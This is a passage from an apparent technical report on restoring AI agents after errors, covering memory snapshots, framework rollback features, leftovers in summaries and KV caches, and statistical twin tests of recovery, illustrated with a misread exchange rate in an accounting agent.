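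Whole-memory snapshots keep memories consistent with each other better than per-record revisions do. If the reviewer rolls back only the rule about multiplying invoices, the memory that the company is too large for tax relief stays active, although it came from the same misreading. Restoring the whole memory to step 11 removes both, but it also removes a supplier's new phone number that the agent saved at step 50. Per-record revisions would keep the phone number, but the reviewer would have to find every affected memory to remove the errors.

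Storage also differs. Suppose the memory starts empty and each write adds one record of 1 KB. If the harness saves the whole memory after every write, the snapshots take up

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 KB

after n writes. For 1,000 writes, the options compare as follows:

| What the harness saves | Storage |
|---|---|
| The whole memory after every write | 500.5 MB |
| Only the new record each time | 1 MB |
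| An event log, plus the whole memory every 100 writes | 6.5 MB |

In the last row, the log takes 1 MB and the ten snapshots take 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 KB = 5.5 MB. Restoring any version then requires one snapshot and at most 99 events. This seems a good compromise for most agents, since it can restore the whole memory to any earlier state with little storage and replay.

A harness can also avoid copying records that haven't changed. *Memorix* (2026) describes a file store that saves each piece of content under its hash and keeps a separate versioned tree of where each piece belongs. Two versions that contain the same file can share one stored copy. Deleting a file marks it as deleted without removing the content.

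Restoring a memory also depends on how long its revisions are kept. Memory Bank keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but only for 48 hours after a memory is deleted. The service can delete a memory automatically when new information seems to contradict it. If the accounts agent's misreading caused it to delete a correct memory about exchange rates, the reviewer would have two days to recover it. Some of the silent incidents that Wu studied lasted for weeks, so the error could go unnoticed until after that deadline.

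### What the frameworks restore

The official documentation for four widely used tools describes quite different kinds of rollback:

| Tool | What goes back | What stays as it is | What happens to the old history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph time travel | The saved state of one conversation thread | The long-term store and outside systems | It stays, and a fork adds a new branch |
| Google ADK session rewind | One session's state and files | State and files shared across sessions, and outside systems | It stays in the log, but the model no longer reads it |
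| OpenAI Agents SDK sessions | Items in the conversation | Everything outside the conversation | The basic undo command removes items |
| Google Memory Bank revisions | One long-term memory | Other memories and the conversation | Revisions remain until they expire |

No single feature restores everything in the accounts. The reviewer could restore the conversation with LangGraph time travel and the ledger from a backup, but would still have to deal with long-term memory. LangChain's *Persistence* explains that LangGraph keeps this memory in a store that its checkpoints don't cover.

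In ActiveGraph, "replay" means reusing recorded results, but LangChain's *Use time travel* explains that LangGraph's replay runs all later steps again, including model calls and requests to outside services. Replaying the accounts from step 11 in LangGraph could therefore post the revenue a second time.

LangGraph's fork suits the accounts better because it lets the reviewer change the state before continuing. The reviewer can enter the correct rate and mark the reading step as done, so the model can't misread the document again. This works only if the workflow stores the rate as a separate value. By default, LangGraph treats a nested workflow as a single step, so if the misreading happened inside one, the reviewer would have to restart from before that workflow.

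OpenAI's *Sessions* describes a simpler feature that lets a developer remove the latest item from a conversation, repeat this to go further back, or clear the session. An advanced version can open a new branch from an earlier turn. In the documentation's example, the developer replaces a mistyped question right after the agent has answered it. For an error found 48 steps later, the developer would have to remove everything since, and the basic command keeps no copy of what it removes.

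### Git-Context-Controller and ESAA

*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent Git-like commands for its own history. COMMIT records a milestone, BRANCH opens a separate line of work, MERGE combines two lines, and CONTEXT retrieves older material. All branches share a roadmap, and each has its own commit summaries, detailed log and file of project facts.

They tested the system on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, using Claude 4 Sonnet. The model solved 67.2% without the system and 69.1% with only the roadmap and commits. Adding a searchable detailed log raised the score to 75.3%, the largest gain. Adding project facts brought it to 77.8%, and adding branching and merging brought it to 80.2%. Access to the original steps evidently helped more than milestone summaries alone. But these were ordinary coding tasks, so the results don't measure how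 well an agent recovers from a false belief.

The commits could even preserve an error. The agent decides when to commit and writes the summary itself, partly from the previous summary. If the accounts agent committed at step 20, the summary would list revenue of €1,250,000 as finished work. A new branch starts from the latest commit, so it would inherit the figure. A reviewer could still find the agent's reading of the rate in the detailed log.

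dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, takes the record out of the agent's hands. The agent can only propose changes in a fixed format. A separate program checks each proposal, adds it to an append-only log, writes the files and computes the project's current state from the log. Nobody can reopen a completed task. If it turns out to have a defect, a new event reports the problem and starts a correction. For the accounts, this would leave the wrong revenue in the record and put the correction after it.

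The program also replays the log and compares a hash of the result with the stored state. This check passed in both case studies, a small website with 49 events and a clinical dashboard with 86 events and 31 of 50 tasks complete. It confirms only that the state matches the log, so it would still pass if the log recorded the wrong exchange rate.

The dashboard's log is about 15 KB, or roughly 175 bytes per event. That is enough to rebuild a list of tasks and who completed them, but far too little to hold the agents' replies or the files they wrote. Anyone recovering an agent's beliefs from a log has to check that the log contains them.

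*ESAA-Conversational* (2026) applies the idea to conversations that several coding agents share. One program records the visible conversation, and a separate process derives the state that the agents read, so a reviewer can discard a bad interpretation and make a new one from the original text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the same arrangement for long-term memory, because overwriting a memory in place leaves no record to rebuild it from. But the rebuild must exclude the withdrawn events, or the false rule may return.

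### What makes a point known to be good

A reviewer with a full set of versions still has to choose which one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the newest stored version from the newest one that current evidence supports. In its example, an agent saves an approved document as checkpoint A and an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a check, and then a tool call fails. A system that always restores the latest checkpoint would return to B, although A is the better choice.

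If the agent later repairs B, the bad choice won't be visible in the finished document. Zhang and Liu showed this in controlled tests, including 20 paired file tasks, where a system could restore a rejected version exactly and still finish successfully. They supplied the rules for which versions were acceptable, so the tests don't show how to recognise a good version without such rules.

Passing a check shows only that a version is correct in what the check covers. The version at step 20 of the accounts would pass a check that the tax provision is 20% of revenue, but this is no evidence that the exchange rate is right. Step 11 is a good restore point because the reviewer can compare its contents with the source documents and confirm that the agent hadn't yet read the rate.

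Approval can also expire. The supplier checks were correct at step 31, but if a supplier changes banks at step 55, the result for that supplier no longer holds. Restoring a good version also doesn't make every next action safe. If the agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, restoring an approved ledger doesn't justify paying again.

The most recent checkpoint often contains the error, because undetected errors tend to start early. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 37 of 88 runs, the error entered before the step that human annotators had labelled the decisive mistake, by a median of three steps, so a checkpoint just before the labelled mistake may already contain the error.

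Deleting old checkpoints makes this worse. Suppose the accounts harness saves a checkpoint every five steps and keeps the latest five. At step 60, it has checkpoints from steps 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and all of them contain the wrong rate. LangChain suggests deleting old checkpoints to save space, which is reasonable if they are kept for longer than an error is likely to go undetected. A harness could also keep a few old checkpoints that have passed thorough checks and delete most of those in between.

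Failed recoveries can also guide later ones. To choose a checkpoint, Yu and colleagues' method excludes those known to lead to dead ends and gives the model a count of how often the agent has returned to each of the others. Zhang and Liu allow at most three recovery attempts in one of their systems and keep the count outside the restored state. Otherwise each rollback would reset the count, and the agent could return to the same bad version indefinitely.

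## What a rollback leaves behind and how to test for it

An agent can still act on the misread exchange rate after a reviewer restores the right version, because a copy of the rate may remain somewhere the rollback didn't reach. The reviewer can test for this by comparing the agent with a twin, an otherwise identical agent that never had the error. After a **complete restoration**, the agent behaves as its twin would, apart from differences due to knowledge the reviewer kept on purpose.

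*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a twin to define forgetting, for example when a user withdraws a home address that the agent has already read. If the agent read the item at step τ and is now at step T, the twin is what the agent would have become by step T without the item. The two share every step before τ. Any step from τ onwards may depend on the item, so in the worst case an exact restoration has to rerun T − τ + 1 steps. For the accounts, that is 60 − 12 + 1 = 49 steps, as many as a rewind to step 11 undoes.

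The twin for the accounts has to be slightly different. The rate document is correct and should stay, so the twin reads the same document at step 12, gets the rate right and continues from there.

The comparison is harder when a rewind keeps some knowledge on purpose. If the agent keeps a lesson, as in the method by Yu and colleagues, it may check exchange rates more carefully than its twin does. Giving the twin the same lesson solves this, because any remaining difference is then unintended.

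### Places that a rollback misses

Few systems offer any rollback at all. The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Where one exists, it can still miss several places:

| Place | What could remain in the accounts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | An entry for the deleted rule, or a similar record that repeats it | Rebuild the index from the corrected records |
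| Cached summary | Revenue of €1,250,000 | Write a new summary from corrected items |
| Notes in files | A plan that marks both ledger entries as done | Correct the file and make the agent reload it |
| Other agents' contexts | The wrong revenue, passed to an agent that drafts the tax return | Correct or restart that agent too |
| Uncommitted memory writes | The rule to multiply by 1.25, waiting to be saved | Cancel pending writes before restoring the memory |
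| KV cache | The model's computation for text that the harness has removed | Rebuild the cache or cut it back |

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) measured the first problem in a model that looks up facts in an external database. The model almost never gave a deleted answer when the search was off, but with the search on, it still gave 13.6% of the deleted answers in one version of the test because the search found similar records.

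In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used a twin test to check whether summaries retain deleted information. One copy of an agent received a made-up secret, saved it and built a summary. The experimenters then deleted the original record. The agent's twin went through the same steps without the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from the first copy in 136 of 200 cases and from the twin in none. When the memory held only the secret's parts and a rule for joining them, three small models still reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases.

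An agent that has already read a file may keep using the old contents after the file is corrected. For example, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, changes to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions, don't apply mid-session.

### How the KV cache carries an old conclusion

A model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token, and the KV cache stores them. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which parts of the text matter, then uses the values for those parts.

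Each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so a server can reuse the cache only up to the first change. Leftovers in the cache are hard to spot. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, for instance, its cache holds keys, values and hashes of the content but no raw text, so a text search couldn't find a wrong revenue figure there.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows that updating only part of a cache can leave a model acting on the old information. In one test, the rules allowed an agent to cancel an order only if its status was "pending". Li changed the status to "shipped" and recomputed the cache for that word alone. The models still decided to cancel, but they refused when Li also recomputed everything after the word. The models had already worked out the answer while reading the prompt and stored it in the cache entries for later tokens,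 such as punctuation and line breaks. The status word's own entries accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

Two other fixes took less work. If an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before deciding, updating the one word was enough. Adding a short correction at the end of the prompt also worked, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and think again lowered the probability of the right decision from about 1.0 to 0.81. This is a small reason to state the right exchange rate plainly in a correction.

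Yao and colleagues removed a single item from the cache and kept the rest. The agents still revealed the item in 13% to 93% of episodes, depending on the benchmark, and their actions differed more from the twin's than when the item was left in. In the accounts, the cache entries for the supplier checks may also carry traces of the misread rate. Cutting the cache back to step 11 avoids this, because the model computed the earlier entries without the misreading.

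### A discarded branch that still changed decisions

Rewinding the transcript doesn't necessarily rewind the cache. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied applications that save time by keeping a session's cache between turns and sending the model only the new text. If such an application drops a branch from its transcript but keeps the cache, the model still continues from the removed text.

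In their main experiment, an agent had to send a document to a recipient named in its instructions. Before it decided, it explored a branch that mentioned a different recipient, and the application then discarded that branch. The agent reached the decision in one of two conditions:

- **Old cache.** The cache still included the discarded branch.
- **Rebuilt cache.** The server had computed the cache again from the remaining transcript.

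The new text at the decision step was identical in both conditions and didn't mention the other recipient, so only the cache could have caused a different choice.

Zhang and Yang tested seven open-weight models, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, in nine cases each. The discarded branch changed the decision in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When they replaced the other recipient's name in the old cache with the same number of neutral tokens, all 25 decisions returned to normal, which rules out the cache's length as the cause. In all 63 cases, removing the branch from the transcript but keeping the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the branch in the prompt.

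The branch changed 7 of 21 decisions even when it only stated a recipient and gave no instruction, which is the closest case to an honest mistake like the misread rate. Susceptibility varied widely by model, with two changing their decision in all nine cases and three in none.

The fault also appeared with LangGraph's time travel feature. Zhang and Yang used it to return to a checkpoint before the decision and confirmed that LangGraph's saved state no longer contained the branch. The old cache still changed 25 of 45 decisions across five models, and rebuilding the cache again reduced this to zero. LangGraph worked as documented, and the documented behavior doesn't include restoring a cache that another program keeps.

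Telling the model to ignore anything from a discarded branch only reduced the number of changed decisions in those five models from 25 to 14. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back, and loading a copy saved before the branch all worked equally well, and each affects only one session. Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server with 64 sessions, rebuilding one session's cache adds about 0.1 seconds, while clearing every session's cache adds 6.5 seconds in total.

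The result applies to caches that an application keeps for a session and extends with new text. vLLM and SGLang, widely used programs for running models, are exempt by default because they reuse a cache only where it matches the text of the request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, its prompt cache also requires an exact match from the beginning of the prompt. This suggests that it is exempt, though outsiders can't inspect it.

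### Restored state and unchanged behaviour

A twin test compares behaviour, but an agent can behave normally while its internal state is still wrong. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the three models that never changed their decision had the same stale cache as the others and might have acted on it if asked a different question. If an agent's internal state exactly matches its twin's, their behaviour will match on every question, including untested ones.

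In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the stored keys and values for one exchange from a small model's memory. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when a prompt told it to forget them. But a statistical test could still distinguish some of the edited memories from ones that had never contained the exchange, because the exchange had already influenced later entries.

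Behaviour can also look clean because the test measures the wrong thing. Yao and colleagues gave agents a user's wish to avoid one brand, withdrew it, and then asked them to choose between two nearly equivalent providers. They made 60 choices with each method:

| What the experimenters did | Still avoided the brand | Mentioned the old wish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Deleted the memory record | 100% | 0% |
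| Told the agent to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Removed the source but kept summaries and plans | 80% | 0% |
| Restored the earlier state and reran the later steps | 32% | 0% |
| Twin that never saw the wish | 32% | 0% |

Every method would have passed a test that searched the agents' replies for the old wish. The twin's rate is just as important, because without it a tester might mistake the 32% after the rerun for a sign of leftover influence.

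Scoring can hide leftovers too. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, two models were scored as recovering no secrets, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The models had followed the requested format, but the scoring program checked a different field for the answer. ChronoMem's behavioural test had a related limit because it scored whether answers were correct, not whether they contained later information.

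### Logging each move between stores

A log of what moved where can show which places a rollback has to reach. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed that the harness write a record whenever state moves from one store to another:

| Move | What the harness records |
|---|---|
| Tool result enters the context | Its source, trust level and hash, and the call that produced it |
| Harness assembles a prompt | Hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and fetched memories |
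| Compaction | Which identifiers and user constraints the summary kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The passages behind the memory, who wrote it and the result of any check |
| Merging of memories | The entries that went in and any that the new one replaces |
| Action | The tool, its arguments, what they were based on and who approved it |
| Rollback | The restored versions of the environment, transcript and memory, the matching cache, and effects that still stand |
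| Handover to another agent | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |

For the accounts, the rollback record would show a ledger from before step 15 alongside a transcript, memory and cache from step 60. This would reveal the mismatch between agent and environment before the agent acted on it. If a provider hides its cache, the harness can only record that the cache is hidden and resend the whole prompt in a way that prevents cache reuse.

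Shah and Kathrotia tested a working version on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with an injected fault. The six kinds of fault included constraints lost in compaction and a rollback that left the old cache in place. In the faulty runs, the full records identified the exact step that caused the problem 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an ordinary log of tool calls and 10.8% for a standard trace of the agent's activity. Accuracy fell to 48.3% when the records lacked the links that show which passages each item came from. Most records took less than 25 microseconds to write, and their average size was about half a kilobyte.

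The 98.3% is probably much higher than a reviewer could expect in practice. The same team chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, and none of the six kinds of fault involved a model misreading a correct document. Duan and colleagues' method for finding root errors also did far better on planted errors than on natural ones. In the accounts, the log would show a correct rate document entering the context and a normal reply, so someone would still have to notice that the reply was wrong. After that, the links could lead the reviewer to the summary, the saved rule and any other agent that received the revenue.

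### Running the twin test

Testing the accounts agent directly after the incident makes little sense. Building its twin means redoing steps 12 to 60, and the reviewer could then simply use the twin. The test is more useful for checking a recovery procedure in advance, on a practice run with a planted error:

1. Run the agent to step 11 and copy its complete state.
2. Give one copy the misread rate and the other the correct rate, and run both to step 60.
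3. Apply the recovery procedure to the first copy. If it adds a lesson, give the second copy the same lesson.
4. Save both states and start every test from a fresh copy of one of them.
5. Ask about the error, its dependents and unrelated facts, and compare how often each agent is wrong.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also branches runs from an identical state, so that any difference between them comes from the recovery. It counts both the failures that a recovery fixes and the successes that it turns into failures. Here, the unrelated questions detect successes turned into failures, because a procedure that wipes the supplier checks would pass any test with questions only about exchange rates.

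Testing fresh copies of the agent keeps the test from contaminating the agent itself. When Saleh and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B save a secret it had just revealed, it revealed the secret again in 76 of 76 later sessions, up from 64 of 76.

The questions should also vary in form. On one benchmark, Yao and colleagues' agents that were told to forget an item revealed nothing when a task didn't call for it, but six differently worded questions recovered it every time. For the accounts, a tester could ask for the exchange rate directly and also give the agent an invoice to convert.

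Suppose the tester runs each agent 200 times on one question of each type. The figures are invented:

| Question | Restored agent wrong | Twin wrong | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: how much is a $50,000 invoice in euros? | 11 (5.5%) | 4 (2.0%) | 3.5 (0.4 to 6.6) |
| Dependent: is the company too large for the small-firm tax relief? | 36 (18.0%) | 6 (3.0%) | 15.0 (10.1 to 19.9) |
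| Unrelated: are supplier 17's bank details correct? | 5 (2.5%) | 4 (2.0%) | 0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |

The interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n is 200. It is only approximate for rates this low.

A small or statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that the agents are the same, since a test with too few runs will rarely find a difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference before the test. Two things count as equivalent only if the whole interval estimate of their difference lies within that margin. In one of the paper's examples, which compared ways of training a model, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and reaching an 80% chance took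 twelve runs per method.

With a margin of 5 points, the unrelated question passes. The dependent question fails, which suggests that the record about tax relief is still in memory. The result for the error is inconclusive because the interval extends past 5. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends reporting "inconclusive" as a separate verdict instead of forcing a pass or a fail.

With 1,000 runs of each agent and the same error rates, the interval for the error would narrow to 2.1–4.9 points, and the restored agent would pass. It would still make more conversion errors than its twin, so a 5-point margin is too wide for a company's ledger.

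A few correct answers are weak evidence that the error is gone. The restored agent in the table gets 94.5% of conversions right, so it has a 57% chance (0.945¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right. One wrong answer is also weak evidence that the error remains, because the twin has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten.

If an agent makes no mistakes in n runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred correct runs are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a mistake.

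Repeated runs are still needed when the model is set to choose its most likely output every time, because results can vary with how the server groups requests (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026). An operator who fully controls the model's randomness can run a stronger test by giving the restored agent and its twin matching random seeds and checking that they produce exactly the same text. Yao and colleagues found an exact match in all 450 trials.

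Questioning the same restored agent again measures only one restoration. The recovery procedure might work better or worse on another practice run, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure, preferably with different planted errors.

Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, which costs $500 to $1,500 at $5 to $15 per complex run. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping once the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Asking a saved copy of the agent short questions also costs much less than complete runs, so a tester can afford many more of them.
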